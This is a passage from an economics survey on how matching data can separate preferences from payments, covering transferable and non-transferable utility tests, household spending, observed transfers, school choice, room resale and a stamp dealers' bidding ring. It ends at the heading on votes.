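Marshall compares the two sets of estimates for one village where the test rejects TU, using the network of all relationships among 112 households. The coefficient on the quality of the partner's roof is 0.117 (standard error 0.042) under TU and 0.103 (standard error 0.070) under NTU, and only the TU estimate is statistically significant. The two models measure utility on different scales, so it is more informative to compare the roof with another characteristic within each model. A better roof adds as much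 to a partner's attractiveness as 0.84 of an extra room under TU, but only as much as 0.37 of a room under NTU.

An observer who wrongly assumed that partners could pay each other freely could therefore overstate how much villagers care about roofs. However, the NTU estimate is too imprecise to show that they don't care, and most of the other conclusions are the same under both models. Four coefficients change sign between the models, but none is statistically significant under either. One is for whether the partner belongs to a disadvantaged caste group, and the others are for how much the two households differ in rooms, roof and electricity.

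Neither model can identify whose preferences these estimates reflect. Households with good roofs may have more links because others want to link with them, or because they want more links themselves. Under TU, the probability of a link depends only on the sum of these two effects. Under NTU, Marshall shows that swapping the effects of a household's own characteristics with the effects of its partner's characteristics leaves the probability of every link unchanged. His village estimates are informative about what people want in a partner only because he assumes that a household's own rooms and roof don't affect how much it wants links.

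### How much depends on the distribution of tastes

With another distribution of tastes, no amount of data on links could tell TU from NTU. Suppose that a person whose systematic utility from a link is x, which is never above zero, accepts with probability exp(x), independently of the other person. Under NTU, two people with utilities x and y then form a link with probability

exp(x) · exp(y) = exp(x + y).

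This depends only on the sum, as it does under transferable utility. An observer could explain the same links by assuming that payments are free and that the pair's combined taste term has this distribution.

The example is artificial, but the logistic distribution, a common alternative to the normal, comes close to it when links are rare. The two distributions differ more in the tails, although Marshall argues that they are so similar that the choice between them makes little practical difference. Among pairs who link once or twice in a hundred under NTU, a pair with utilities of −1 and −3 links about 10 per cent less often than a pair with −2 and −2 if the taste terms are independent and logistic. If the terms are instead normal with the same standard deviation, the unequal pair links about 22 per cent less often. The evidence against free payments would thus be much weaker if tastes were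 logistic.

Assuming the wrong distribution can also lead to a false rejection. Pairs with a very low or very high total number of rooms must consist of similar households, so the largest differences in rooms occur among pairs with middling totals. If the TU model predicts too many links among these pairs because the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, unequal households will appear to avoid each other.

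Marshall also leaves out unrecorded differences between households, such as some being more sociable than others, and says that a more general test would be valuable. Gao and colleagues allow for such differences without specifying the distribution of tastes. Suppose that one villager is more popular than another among farmers but less popular among traders. A general difference in sociability can't explain the switch, so recorded characteristics must play a part. Gao and colleagues use such reversals to estimate the relative importance of those characteristics, and their model covers both NTU and TU. An observer can therefore learn something about who links with whom without deciding whether payments are possible, but the method doesn't test whether they are.

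### What different marriage markets could show

Marriage counts can also carry information about how easily partners can pay each other. Alfred Galichon, Scott Kominers and Simon Weber set out a general ITU framework for this in *Costly Concessions* (2019). For each kind of couple, a frontier gives the highest net utility the husband can have at each level of the wife's net utility. Under TU the frontier is a straight line because the two net utilities always add up to the joint surplus. Under NTU it is a corner because neither spouse can get more than his or her intrinsic utility.

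In one intermediate version, the spouses share a fixed budget and an extra pound matters less to whoever already has more. Write U and V for the husband's and wife's systematic net utilities and α and γ for their intrinsic utilities, as in Choo and Siow's model. The frontier is

exp((U − α)/k) + exp((V − γ)/k) = 2,

where a larger k means that utility passes more easily between them, with NTU and TU as the two extremes.

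With Choo and Siow's assumptions about tastes, the counts in one market give U and V, and therefore one point on the frontier. A single point fits any k. If other markets have the same preferences but a different ratio of men to women, they give other points, which show how the frontier curves. Suppose again that 100 men and 100 women form 60 couples, with one type on each side. These four explanations fit that market equally well, but predict different numbers of couples elsewhere:

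| Explanation | 100 men, 100 women | 200 men, 100 women | 100 men, 200 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free payments | 60 | 78 | 78 |
| Lossy payments (k = 1, both sexes equally keen) | 60 | 71 | 71 |
| No payments, women keener than men | 60 | 71 | 60 |
| Free payments, women's tastes twice as dispersed as men's | 60 | 71 | 86 |

If the observer saw 71 couples in the second market, he could reject the hypothesis that payments are free and men's and women's tastes vary equally. He could not yet conclude that payments were lossy or impossible, because women's tastes might vary more than men's. The third market would distinguish between the remaining explanations. If k is positive and finite, enough variation of this kind could identify α, γ and k separately. Under TU, α and γ cannot be identified separately, because a straight line determines only their sum.

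All this requires preferences to be the same in every market, which is doubtful when whatever changed the sex ratio also affected the people themselves. Men born during Sichuan's famine were scarce, and they married less often than Siow's model predicted, which he blamed on poor health. Lossy payments could be part of the explanation, because they also make the scarcer sex marry less often than under TU, as the table shows.

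### Household spending

Economists have also tested TU on couples' spending. In this setting, TU means that the spouses can trade utility one for one whatever prices and incomes are, with each spouse's utility measured on a fixed scale. This restricts their preferences as well as the payments between them. Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, work out exactly which preferences qualify. Call the goods that both spouses enjoy together, such as heating, public goods, and let m be the money one spouse has for private spending. For given public goods X and private prices p, the most utility that spouse can get must take the form

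v = a(X, p) · m + b(X, p),

where a is the same for both spouses but b may differ. A pound that passes from one to the other then always moves the same amount of utility.

Couples can fail this condition even if they freely give each other cash. In an example adapted from Chiappori and Gugl, the husband spends half of his private money on a certain good and the wife spends a third of hers. If the good's price doubles, a pound loses 29 per cent of its value to him but only 21 per cent to her. No fixed utility scales can then make one spouse's loss from a transfer equal the other's gain at both prices. Evidence against transferable utility in household spending therefore doesn't show that spouses can't pay each other.

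Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2015), in *Is utility transferable?*, give a test that needs only the household's total purchases and their prices. It assumes generalized quasi-linear preferences, a special case in which utility rises in a straight line with the amount of one particular private good, at a rate that depends on the public goods and is the same for both spouses. Write q(t) and Q(t) for the private and public goods bought in period t, and p(t) and P(t) for their prices. The data pass if each P(t) can be split into two parts, A(t) and B(t), that meet two conditions. The public goods at prices A(t) must satisfy GARP, the consistency condition for a single shopper, and there must be numbers U(t) such that

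U(t) ≤ U(s) + p(s) · (q(t) − q(s)) + B(s) · (Q(t) − Q(s))

for every pair of periods.

The particular good may be money spent outside the survey, and the test still works if nobody records it. Varian, by contrast, showed that the theory of a single shopper is untestable when one quantity is unseen. The test works here because generalized quasi-linear preferences limit how the unseen money can affect utility.

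In the working-paper version of *Is utility transferable?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) applied the test to 1,585 Spanish households. Each was headed by a couple in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labour force, and each had recorded its spending on 15 kinds of goods for eight quarters. The researchers treated household energy, services and cleaning products as public goods. About 49 per cent of the households passed. None passed a stricter test for ordinary quasi-linear preferences, under which extra income never changes how much of the recorded goods a household buys.

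The households' pass rate isn't good evidence for TU, because random purchases passed more often. The researchers built these purchases for each household by drawing budget shares from the whole sample, and on average about 60 per cent passed. They also scored each household by how surprising its result was, and suggest that the two peaks in the scores may separate households that fit TU from those that don't. But the scoring rule produces two peaks almost automatically, because every household that passes gets a positive score and every household that fails gets a negative one.

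Small errors in the recorded prices could explain all the failures. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent, the test no longer rejects TU for any household. Cherchye and colleagues regard this as strong support for TU. However, the test can reject very little when prices are this uncertain. Errors of 1.6 per cent would also make every household's choices consistent with ordinary quasi-linear preferences, even though it is hard to believe that extra income never changes what people buy.

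Even an exact pass would be weak evidence about payments between partners. Cherchye and colleagues prove that a household's data pass the test for two people exactly when they would pass the test for one person with generalized quasi-linear preferences. Someone who lives alone and has nobody to pay can therefore pass.

A failure does not refute TU either. Generalized quasi-linear preferences are sufficient for TU, but Chiappori and Gugl show that they are not necessary when there are several private goods, and the Spanish data contain twelve. For example, suppose each spouse needs a minimum amount of every good and wants to divide the remaining money among the goods in fixed proportions. TU holds if the spouses agree on the proportions and on the minimum amounts of the public goods, even if they need different minimum amounts of the private goods. But these preferences are never generalized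 quasi-linear when there is more than one private good.

Chiappori and Gugl suggest a test that allows for preferences like these. A researcher would estimate how each spouse's private purchases change with his or her private budget while the public goods stay the same, and check whether the relationship is a straight line with the same slope for both. The test requires records of who consumed what. It also requires the prices of public goods to vary, so that the researcher can separate the effect of public goods from that of unrecorded tastes. Chiappori and Gugl leave open whether anyone can test for transferable utility without this price variation.

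## Data that separate preferences from payments

Even an observer who is certain that partners can pay each other needs data beyond the matches to learn who paid whom and what each partner wanted apart from the money. With a record of the payments, the observer can work out each partner's share of the joint surplus. Where payments are impossible, the observer can learn about each side from employers that hire several people, from reported rankings, or from variables that affect only one side. All these methods can give wrong answers, usually with no sign of error, if a payment is missing from the record. Data on household spending are an exception, because they can be used to put limits on unrecorded payments.

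### Splitting the surplus with a recorded payment

Take again the 100 men and 100 women who form 60 couples. In Choo and Siow's model, the counts give a net utility of 0.405 for each side and a joint surplus of 0.811, but they fit any payment τ from wife to husband. If the observer knows τ, he can work out the intrinsic utilities:

α = U − τ and γ = V + τ.

If wives pay 1, for example, α is −0.595 and γ is 1.405, so the typical man marries only for the money.

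If the records leave out an amount d of the payment, the observer estimates α + d and γ − d. When only 0.3 of the payment appears in the records, d is 0.7, and he puts α at 0.105 and γ at 0.705. He wrongly concludes that the typical man would marry without being paid. The two errors cancel in the sum, so the estimated surplus is still 0.811 and the model still fits the counts perfectly. If the observer knows only that d lies between 0 and D, he can say that α lies between 0.105 − D and 0.105.

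Payments are also measured in pounds, whereas U and V are in units of the random taste term. Suppose wives pay husbands £1,000 and the records are complete. If one unit of taste is worth £1,000 to a man, α is £405 − £1,000 = −£595. If it is worth £4,000, α is £1,622 − £1,000 = £622. So the observer has to know how widely tastes vary in money terms before he can tell whether the typical man would marry unpaid.

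### What the spread of payments reveals

Salanié (2015), in *Identification in Separable Matching with Observed Transfers*, shows that payments can be used to measure how widely tastes vary only under some assumptions about whose tastes the personal terms describe. In Choo and Siow's model, a man's term is his own liking for women of a certain type. The payment is then the same in all couples of the same two types, so it cannot be used to measure how widely tastes vary. Salanié finds this case implausible because it implies that a woman does not care which man of a given type she marries.

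Suppose instead that a man's term measures how much women of a certain type like him in particular. Competition then passes the full value of their liking on to him, so the payment from wife to husband is

τ = a constant for the two types + women's liking for him − men's liking for her.

The average payment for each kind of couple is still not enough, because a change in the unknown constant can offset any change in the assumed tastes. Data on every couple's payment are much more informative. If the two liking terms follow Gumbel distributions, the variance of the payments depends on the sum of the squares of their scales and the skewness depends on the difference of the cubes, so the observer can solve for both scales. A long tail of large payments to husbands, for example, implies that women's liking varies more from man to man than men's liking does from woman to woman. The observer can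 use other features of the payment distribution to check the Gumbel assumption.

Knowing these scales also helps determine whether two traits are complements. Salanié proves that if tastes vary more for some types than for others, a surplus with complementarity and one without it may fit the counts and average payments equally well. This ambiguity matters more in some tables than in others. In the earlier example of M1 and M3 men with W1 and W2 wives, the estimated complementarity would change sign only if the scale for W1 women were about 27 times as large as all the others.

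Researchers can also use individual payments to test separability, the assumption that no two partners suit each other for reasons specific to that pair. In a labour market, it implies that if one worker earns £2,000 more than another of the same recorded type at one firm, he would also earn £2,000 more at any other firm of that type. Salanié suggests measuring how well a regression with a separate effect for each person explains the payments. But if everyone appears in only one match, the regression fits perfectly whether or not separability holds, so the test needs people who match more than once on otherwise unchanged terms.

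Salanié adds that the method could allow for errors in the recorded payments. This would help with random mistakes. But if every wife secretly pays the same extra sum, the spread of payments doesn't change, so the observer gets the taste scales right and the intrinsic utilities wrong. If the secret sums vary from couple to couple, the observer may get both wrong.

### Profits as well as prices

Firms sometimes report their profits as well as the price of a deal. *Estimating Matching Games with Profit and Price Data* (Fox, Kazempour and Tang, 2024) studies markets in which each supplier matches with one buyer. A supplier's profit is its valuation of the match plus the price, and a buyer's profit is its valuation minus the price. The observer can therefore use the profit and price data to calculate each firm's valuation, which corresponds to intrinsic utility.

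To explain these valuations by the firms' characteristics, Fox and colleagues assume that each firm has one unmeasured quality, which always makes its matches more productive and is unrelated to its measured characteristics. If two suppliers have the same measured characteristics, the more profitable one must then have more of this quality. The method recovers valuations only for matches that formed. For any other pair, stability implies that a match could not have produced more than the two firms' current profits combined.

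An observer can sometimes infer valuations correctly even when part of the payment is secret. Suppose the supplier values a match at 10 and the buyer values it at 80, and the buyer pays 30 openly and 10 in secret. Their true profits are 50 and 40. An observer who sees these profits and only the open price will infer valuations of 20 and 70. But if the accounts also omit the secret payment, the recorded profits are 40 and 50, and he will correctly infer 10 and 80, because the payment is missing from both the profits and the price. He may still misjudge which firms have more of the unmeasured quality.

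Data on prices but not profits are harder to use, because firms do not choose partners for the price alone. A chief executive may accept a lower salary to run a prestigious company, so those with the most unmeasured talent need not be the best paid. Fox and colleagues prove that prices and matches identify both sides' valuations in one model, with normally distributed characteristics and a quadratic formula for what a match produces. They acknowledge that real data can easily refute these restrictions. For other distributions they have no proof and rely on simulations.

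### Costs that every match shares

Price data also cannot identify a cost that is the same for every match. Otani (2022), in *Individual Rationality Conditions of Identifying Matching Costs in Transferable Utility Matching*, considers mergers that all carry the same fixed cost. When the observer compares actual mergers with other possible ones, the cost appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

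Data on firms that stayed independent give a lower bound on the cost of merging, since the cost must have been high enough to keep them apart. If we assume that no firm merges at a loss, data on the firms that did merge give an upper bound. For example, if two firms that merged gained 12 before the cost, and two that stayed apart would have gained 9, the cost lies between 9 and 12.

In Otani's simulations, this worked well only if enough firms stayed independent. When a third of them did, the estimate understated the true cost by about 12 per cent. When fewer than a fifth did, the true cost was somewhat lower, and the estimate understated it by about 63 per cent. He suggests that at least 30 per cent of the firms in the sample should be independent.

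If the observer makes this estimate without using prices, a secret payment between the merging firms doesn't affect it, because their total gain stays the same. But a secret subsidy from a third party makes merging look cheaper by the amount of the subsidy, because the observer cannot tell a low cost from a high one that somebody else partly covers.

### Employers that take several people

Even where partners cannot bargain over pay, an observer may not know which side's preferences explain a match. *Empirical Models of Non-Transferable Utility Matching* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2021) surveys what researchers can learn in such markets. In the simplest model, everyone agrees on how desirable each person on the other side is, so people pair up in order of desirability. Desirability depends on both recorded and unrecorded traits.

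In this model, an observer can use marriages to infer how people weigh two recorded traits against each other. If heavier men with higher wages marry the same kinds of women as lighter men with lower wages, the observer can infer how much extra pay makes up for the extra weight. But Diamond and Agarwal proved that the observer cannot tell how much men's or women's unrecorded traits matter. When couples' recorded traits are poorly matched, the mismatch could be due entirely to the men's unrecorded traits or entirely to the women's.

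Diamond and Agarwal also showed that the problem can be solved when one side takes several partners. Suppose two hospitals look identical in the data and each hires one doctor, one with an exam score of 80 and the other with a score of 60. The hospital that hired the 80 may be better in some unrecorded way, or the doctor with the lower score may have strengths that the exam missed. Now suppose each hospital hires two doctors. If one gets scores of 80 and 80 and the other gets 60 and 60, the hospitals probably differ. If each gets an 80 and a 60, the unrecorded differences are probably between the doctors.

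Agarwal used this idea to study trainee family doctors in the United States. He compared the variation in doctors' characteristics within and between training programmes, and estimated that doctors give up over $23,000 in salary to train at desirable programmes. Agarwal and Somaini call this forgone salary an implicit tuition fee.

The method assumes that salaries are fixed in advance and known to the researcher. If one hospital secretly pays all its doctors a bonus, the hospital will appear to have an attractive unrecorded quality. If it pays the bonus only to high scorers, it may hire one doctor who scored 80 and one who scored 60, when it would otherwise have hired two who scored 60. The researcher will then credit the lower-scoring doctor with talents he may not have.

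Preferences are easier to identify when the observer knows one side's rules, as when schools admit pupils by exam score. A full school's cutoff is the lowest score among the pupils it admitted. Each pupil attends her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she clears, so the observer can treat her school as an ordinary choice from that set. To infer the preferences of pupils with few options from those of pupils with many, the observer has to assume that unrecorded tastes do not vary with scores among pupils with the same recorded characteristics.

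A single bribe can make this inference wrong. Suppose a school's true cutoff is 70, but it secretly takes money to admit a pupil who scored 50. The observer puts the cutoff at 50 and concludes that every pupil who scored between 50 and 70 and went elsewhere could have attended this school but preferred not to.

### Offers, refusals and reported rankings

If the observer could see who turned whom down, he would not need to infer it. Agarwal and Somaini mention two studies of this kind. Hitsch and colleagues used data on whom people on a dating site chose to contact to estimate their preferences. Banerjee and colleagues asked people who had placed matrimonial advertisements in a newspaper to rank the letters they received and say which they would follow up.

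A first message requires no consent, so it reveals more about the sender's preferences than a marriage does. The observer must still assume that people write to those they like best rather than those most likely to reply. A message also reflects any payment the sender expects. A man who writes to a woman because her family is known to give large dowries reveals his net utility, α + τ. If offers state their terms and the terms vary, the observer can use acceptances and refusals to bound the intrinsic utilities, as with the tenant and her rents. But these bounds will be wrong if the parties have agreed further terms in private.

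Some school systems ask families to rank schools and assign places in a way that nobody can gain by lying. If families understand this, an observer can infer that they prefer each school to those they rank below it. The observer learns about second and third choices as well as first ones, without having to know which schools would have admitted the child. It is less clear what can be inferred about schools a family left off its list.

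In other systems, families can gain by ranking schools strategically. Under the Immediate Acceptance mechanism, a school gives priority to pupils who rank it higher, so a family may put a popular school lower to avoid wasting its first choice. The observer can still learn about preferences from such rankings if he assumes that families maximize their expected utility, but he must also know what they believed about their chances of admission.

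Even a truthful ranking orders schools by net utility, which includes any side payments. If someone has promised a family money for sending its child to a certain school, the family has no reason to ignore that money in its ranking, even under a mechanism that rewards honesty. Rankings can also reflect trades that people expect to make later.

### Variables that affect only one side

A variable such as distance can help if it changes how much a pupil wants to attend a school but not how much the school wants her. Suppose a pupil's utility from a school is u − d, where d is the distance to it in kilometres, and the school admits everyone who applies. If 30 per cent of families living 1 kilometre away turn it down, and 60 per cent of those living 3 kilometres away do, then 30 per cent of families think the school is worth travelling 1 kilometre for but not 3. An observer who sees families at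 enough distances can recover the whole distribution of u.

This works only if tastes are unrelated to distance from a school among families with the same recorded characteristics. Families who move to be near a school they like violate this assumption.

When colleges' preferences are also unknown, the observer needs a second variable that affects only them, such as extra admission points for applicants from certain districts. Agarwal and Somaini report a general result, from work then in progress, for markets with a few colleges and many students. If both variables enter utility additively, are unrelated to unrecorded tastes and vary enough, the matches identify the joint distribution of students' and colleges' utilities. But the observer still can't tell whether a full college would rather leave a place empty than admit an applicant it turned down, because the matches show only how the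 applicant compares with the college's cutoff.

The result requires that payments be impossible, as the 60 couples show. Suppose that people care only about a partner's type and that marriage becomes worth 0.2 less to one side. For the case without payments, suppose also that one side is initially more eager to marry than the other by at least 0.2.

| | Couples if men bear the cost | Couples if women bear the cost |
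|---|---|---|
| No payments, men less eager to marry | 55 | 60 |
| No payments, women less eager to marry | 60 | 55 |
| Free payments | 58 | 58 |

Without payments, a cost imposed on one side reduces the number of couples only if that side is the less eager one, so the observer learns which side had been turned away. With unrestricted payments, the number falls by the same amount whichever side bears the cost, so even a perfect one-sided variable cannot separate α from γ. In the large one-to-one markets that Dagsvik and Menzel describe, such a variable would fail even without payments, because the number of couples depends only on the sum of α and γ.

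A hidden payment can also distort estimates when it depends on the variable used to measure preferences, such as travel distance. If schools secretly refund half of every family's travel costs, families will be willing to travel twice as far, and the observer will conclude that they value the schools twice as much as they do.

### How couples divide what they spend

Surveys of household spending typically record what a couple buys, but not who gets it. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2014), in *Household Consumption When the Marriage Is Stable*, use the marriage market to narrow down who gets what. They assume that each spouse gets enough from the marriage not to leave it.

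Suppose Tom earns 600 and Ruth earns 400. They spend 200 on things they share, such as heating, and 800 on private goods, and nobody records how they divide the 800. If Tom left, he could spend 600 on himself. For him to do at least as well by staying, his private goods must be worth at least 400, since the shared goods account for the other 200. By the same reasoning, Ruth must have at least 200 in private goods, which leaves Tom with at most 600.

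Other possible partners narrow the range. Nora earns 500 and now has private goods worth 350 and shared goods worth 200. She and Tom would have 1,100 between them. They could buy the same shared goods, keep Nora's private goods at 350, and have 550 left for Tom. If he has less than 550 now, they would both gain by leaving their partners. Tom's private goods are therefore worth between 550 and 600. In real data Nora's 350 is also unknown, so the researchers use linear programming to find the limits for all the couples together. They don't need to assume transferable utility (TU).

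Cherchye and colleagues applied the method to 62 Dutch couples aged 25 to 40 in which both partners worked. They counted leisure as a private good, priced at each person's wage. Using only the survey's information on who consumed some of the goods, they could place a woman's share of household resources within a range that averaged 44 percentage points. Adding the assumption that marriages are stable narrowed the average range to 24 points. The range was under 2 points for one couple and 55 for another.

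The couples' spending did not quite fit the theory. To make it fit, Cherchye and colleagues assumed that people would lose some income by leaving, and calculated the smallest losses that would explain why nobody left. These averaged only 0.18 per cent of income, although one was almost 9 per cent. The true losses may be larger, because people may also stay for love or for their children. Larger losses widen the ranges. If leaving would cost Tom and Nora 100, his lower limit falls from 550 to 450. Cherchye and colleagues report that assuming a fixed loss, such as 10 per cent for everyone, gave qualitatively similar results.

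The shares show what each spouse gets after any payment between them, not what either would want without it. The observer can still put limits on this unrecorded payment by comparing a spouse's share with his or her earnings. But money from outside the household can mislead the observer. If Tom's mother secretly gives him 100 a month for as long as he stays with Ruth, Tom may be content with 450 of the household's private goods, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he has at least 550.

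### When both spouses must agree to a divorce

So far, either spouse could leave without the other's consent. Freer and Surana (2023), in *Marital Stability With Committed Couples*, study the case where some couples can divorce only by mutual consent. Tom then needs Ruth's agreement and may have to pay her for it. Whether a set of divorces and remarriages is worthwhile depends on what everyone involved has in total, and moving goods from Ruth to Tom does not change that total. Freer and Surana prove that if private goods cost the same in every possible marriage, any division between committed spouses fits the data.

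Price differences can restore the information. If Tom's next marriage would be in a more expensive town than Ruth's, the cost of giving both of them what they have now depends on who has what. Freer and Surana tested this on simulated marriage markets, each made up of 30 childless Dutch couples. The figures are the average width, in percentage points, of the range for the woman's share of private consumption:

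| Divorce rule | Same prices everywhere | Prices vary by up to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Either spouse can leave | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Both must agree and can promise payments | 60.7 | 9.9 |
| Both must agree and cannot promise payments | 60.7 | 60.7 |

Without any theory, the survey gives a range of 60.7 points. When divorce needs consent, price differences help narrow this range only if the spouses can pay each other to agree. If payments were banned, many couples would be unable to agree to a divorce, so their staying together is weak evidence of how they share their goods.

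These figures are optimistic, because the researchers drew the prices in possible marriages at random and treated them as known. Real surveys don't record what people would have paid in marriages that never took place. Researchers therefore usually assume that prices would be the same, and under that assumption the method provides no information about committed couples.

### What each kind of data can recover

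| Data | Main assumptions | What the observer recovers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match counts and average payments | Complete records; known spread of tastes in money terms | Each side's intrinsic utility | The spread of tastes; any unrecorded payment |
| The payment in every match | Separability; known shape of taste distribution; payments reflect liking for individuals | The spread of tastes and each side's intrinsic utility | A secret payment that is the same in every match |
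| Profits and prices | One unmeasured quality per firm, which raises output | Both firms' valuations of the matches that formed | The exact value of other matches |
| Matched and unmatched firms | The same cost for every match; nobody matches at a loss | The common cost | Whether an outside subsidy hides part of it |
| Employers with several recruits | Known pay; everyone agrees on who is desirable | How much unrecorded traits matter on each side | Differences in taste; secret bonuses |
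| Offers and refusals | People approach those they like, whatever their chances | Net utility of the person choosing | The payment that person expects |
| Rankings reported to a truthful mechanism | Families understand that honesty pays | The order of options by net utility | Promises attached to an option |
| Variables that affect only one side | No payments; variables unrelated to unrecorded tastes | The distribution of both sides' utilities | Whether a full college would rather leave a place empty than take those it rejected |
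| Household spending | Stable marriages; known incomes and prices after divorce | A range for each spouse's share | What marriage is worth apart from spending; committed couples' shares if prices do not vary |

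## Bids, votes and reviews shaped by side deals

A tenant who takes a secret refund still ends up in the flat she chose, but other side deals change what people report before the outcome is decided. A student may pick a room only to sell it, and a dealer may bid on stamps he does not want. Even a mechanism that normally rewards honesty can stop doing so if people expect to trade afterwards. A few such deals later came to light, so we can estimate how wrong an observer who didn't know about them would have been.

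### Picking a room in order to sell it

Two students have to divide two rooms between them, and one chooses first. The rooms are worth the following to them:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| First picker | 5 | 6 |
| Second picker | 10 | 1 |

If the students cannot trade, the first picker takes room B. If they can, and she knows how much the second picker wants room A, she does better by taking A. He then has to take B, and would pay up to 9 to swap. If they agree on 4, she ends up with room B and the payment, worth 6 + 4 = 10 to her, instead of the 6 she would have got by choosing B at the start. He ends up with 10 − 4 = 6, instead of the 1 he would get from keeping B.

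An observer who sees only her pick wrongly concludes that she prefers room A. If he also sees the swap but not the money, he can infer that she either changed her mind or received something for picking A and then swapping, since she could have had room B from the start. But he still can't tell which room she prefers. If room A were worth 9 to her instead of 5, she would have made the same pick and accepted the same swap, because 6 + 4 is more than 9. Even if she disclosed the payment, he could infer only that she does not prefer A by more than 4.

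Picking a room for resale is risky. If the second picker turns out to want room B, the first picker has to live in room A, which is worth 5 to her. The gamble is worthwhile if her chance of selling at 4 is above one in five. Trading costs also discourage picking for resale. If the students share equally whatever gain remains after the cost of arranging the swap, she picks A only if that cost is below 8.

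In *Random Serial Dictatorship with Transfers* (2023), Sundar, Gao and colleagues study this problem with Stanford's student housing in mind, where some students informally sell their rooms after the official allocation. Under random serial dictatorship, people choose in random order from whatever is left. If they care only about the rooms and cannot pay each other, everyone does best by picking their favourite, and the result is efficient. Sundar and colleagues show that picking a favourite may no longer be best once people can sell. In their example, the first picker values one room at 20 and the others at 10, but the second picker values one of the others at 200. By taking that room and swapping it with the second picker at a halfway price, the first picker gets 115 instead of 20.

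They also prove that the final allocation is efficient if utility is quasi-linear and trading continues until there are room prices at which each student wants the room he or she holds. The allocation then has the highest possible total value, so an observer can learn something from it about the sum of the students' values, as with marriages under transferable utility (TU). If students trade only in pairs, they may stop before reaching this allocation. In one example with three students, no pair can gain by swapping, although a three-way exchange would raise the total value from 10 to 14.

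With a side payment, two people can both gain from a swap exactly when it raises their total value. This condition is correct, but Sundar and colleagues' proof uses the wrong payment. In the proof, one person pays half of the total gain to the other, which may be more than the payer gains from the swap. A payment of half the difference between their gains always works. In the two-room example, this is (9 − 1)/2 = 4.

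Sundar and colleagues' strategic analysis excludes the two-room case by assuming that nobody picks a room to sell it to someone who has yet to choose. A student may still pick a room to trade with someone who has already chosen. Her best pick is then the remaining room that her trading partner values most, so the observer learns about the partner's taste instead of hers. Picks are reliable if all students put the same value on each room, because no swap can then raise the total value. Nobody trades, and everyone picks their favourite remaining room.

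### Payments that other participants cannot see

The second picker knew about the payment because he made it. In larger groups, two people may hide a payment from the other participants as well as from the observer, and this can change the outcome. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies people who deal with each other repeatedly and can punish those who break an agreement.

In one example, a firm buys up to 10 units of a good each period from two suppliers who can produce it at no cost. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm. If they dealt only once, the firm could make the suppliers compete and keep the whole $10. In repeated dealings, all three might agree that the firm keeps $4 and each supplier gets $3. All three give the present period a weight of one-third and the future two-thirds.

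The firm and one supplier could cut out the other supplier for a period and share the 10 between them. If everyone can see how they share it, the response can depend on the split:

- If the firm keeps 4 or more, it also keeps everything in all later periods. The supplier gets at most 6 now and nothing afterwards, which is worth 2 to him, so he refuses.
- If the firm keeps less than 4, the old agreement simply resumes. The firm has lost money, so it refuses.

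If the split is secret, the response cannot depend on it. Suppose any such deal ends the agreement. The firm can give the supplier the full 10 now, which is worth 3.33 to him, and keep everything later, which is worth 6.67 to the firm. Both do better than under the agreement. Ali and Liu prove that no other system of punishments would sustain the agreement, and that the firm gets the whole surplus.

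More generally, if payments are public, sufficiently patient people can sustain any feasible division that gives each person more than the others could hold them down to. If a group can pay its members secretly, the group as a whole must get at least what it could secure by acting as one person. The others can still see that the group broke the agreement, but not what its members paid each other to do so. The result for secret payments requires transferable utility (TU) within the group.

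These results concern what people can enforce and do not show how to recover preferences, but they can help an observer draw conclusions about payments. If he trusts the model and sees suppliers keep a share of the surplus year after year, he has some evidence that the firm cannot secretly buy one of them off.

### A ring of stamp dealers

For at least 15 years, a ring of stamp dealers made payments to one another that they carefully recorded but hid from the auction houses. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) describes the ring, which was active mainly in New York and had 11 members by the time it collapsed in 1997. Before each public auction, members sent sealed bids for the lots they wanted to a taxi driver employed by the ring. The highest bidder in this private "knockout" got the stamps if the ring won them, and his bid was the most that the ring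 would pay in public. He then compensated the members who had not competed for the stamps at the auction.

Asker gives the figures for a lot that the ring bought at Sotheby's for $6,750:

| Dealer | Knockout bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

Dealer B's bid was $750 above the public price. The winner kept half of this difference, and B and G shared the other half. G's bid was $500 above B's, and G also received half of that $500. J bid less than the public price and got nothing.

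A losing dealer therefore earned more by bidding more. Suppose two members bid in the knockout, and the stamps are worth v to one of them. Let H(b) be the probability that no outsider would pay more than b, and G(b) the probability that the other member bids less than b. The corresponding densities are h and g. The best bid b satisfies

½ H(b)(1 − G(b)) = (b − v)(h(b)G(b) + H(b)g(b)).

The left side is his expected gain in side payments from bidding a dollar more. He collects half of that dollar if the other member outbids him and the ring wins the lot. The right side is his expected loss, because the extra dollar may make him the winner by beating an outsider or the other member. He then gives up b for stamps worth v. If he has some chance of losing the knockout and collecting a payment, the left side is positive, so b must exceed v.

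New York's attorney general obtained the ring's records, and Asker used those for 1,781 lots sold between June 1996 and June 1997. These records include the knockout bids, side payments and public prices. He estimated the distributions in the equation and worked back from each bid to the dealer's valuation. The valuations are not identified with three or more bidders, so he did this only for lots on which exactly two members had bid. In a typical case, a dealer who valued a lot at $800 bid $877.

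Someone who found the knockout bids but ignored the side payments would mistake the bids for the dealers' true valuations and estimate the seller's loss as the second-highest knockout bid minus the public price. In Asker's model, this estimate averages $74 per lot the ring won, while the true loss was between $27 and $37. The true loss is given as a range because nobody recorded the second-highest outside bid. For all the lots on which at least two ring members bid, the naive estimate totals $514,900, while Asker's extrapolation puts the sellers' loss at $207,000 to $269,000.

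These estimates are sensitive to the model, even though the records cover every payment. The 90 per cent confidence intervals range from $16 to $82. If the model leaves out differences between lots that the dealers could see but the catalogues did not record, the estimated loss rises to about $100.

An observer who saw only the public prices would sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate what the stamps were worth to bidders. The ring lowered the price in 27 per cent of the two-bidder cases it won, by an average of 17 per cent. In up to 19 per cent of those cases, its inflated limit pushed the price above the competitive level. The observer would also misjudge why some dealers took part. Dealer D entered 715 knockouts and won 14 per cent of them, but he received $22,251 more in side payments than he paid. He testified that his aim was basically to make money from the other members,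 not to buy stamps.

### Votes and party pressure

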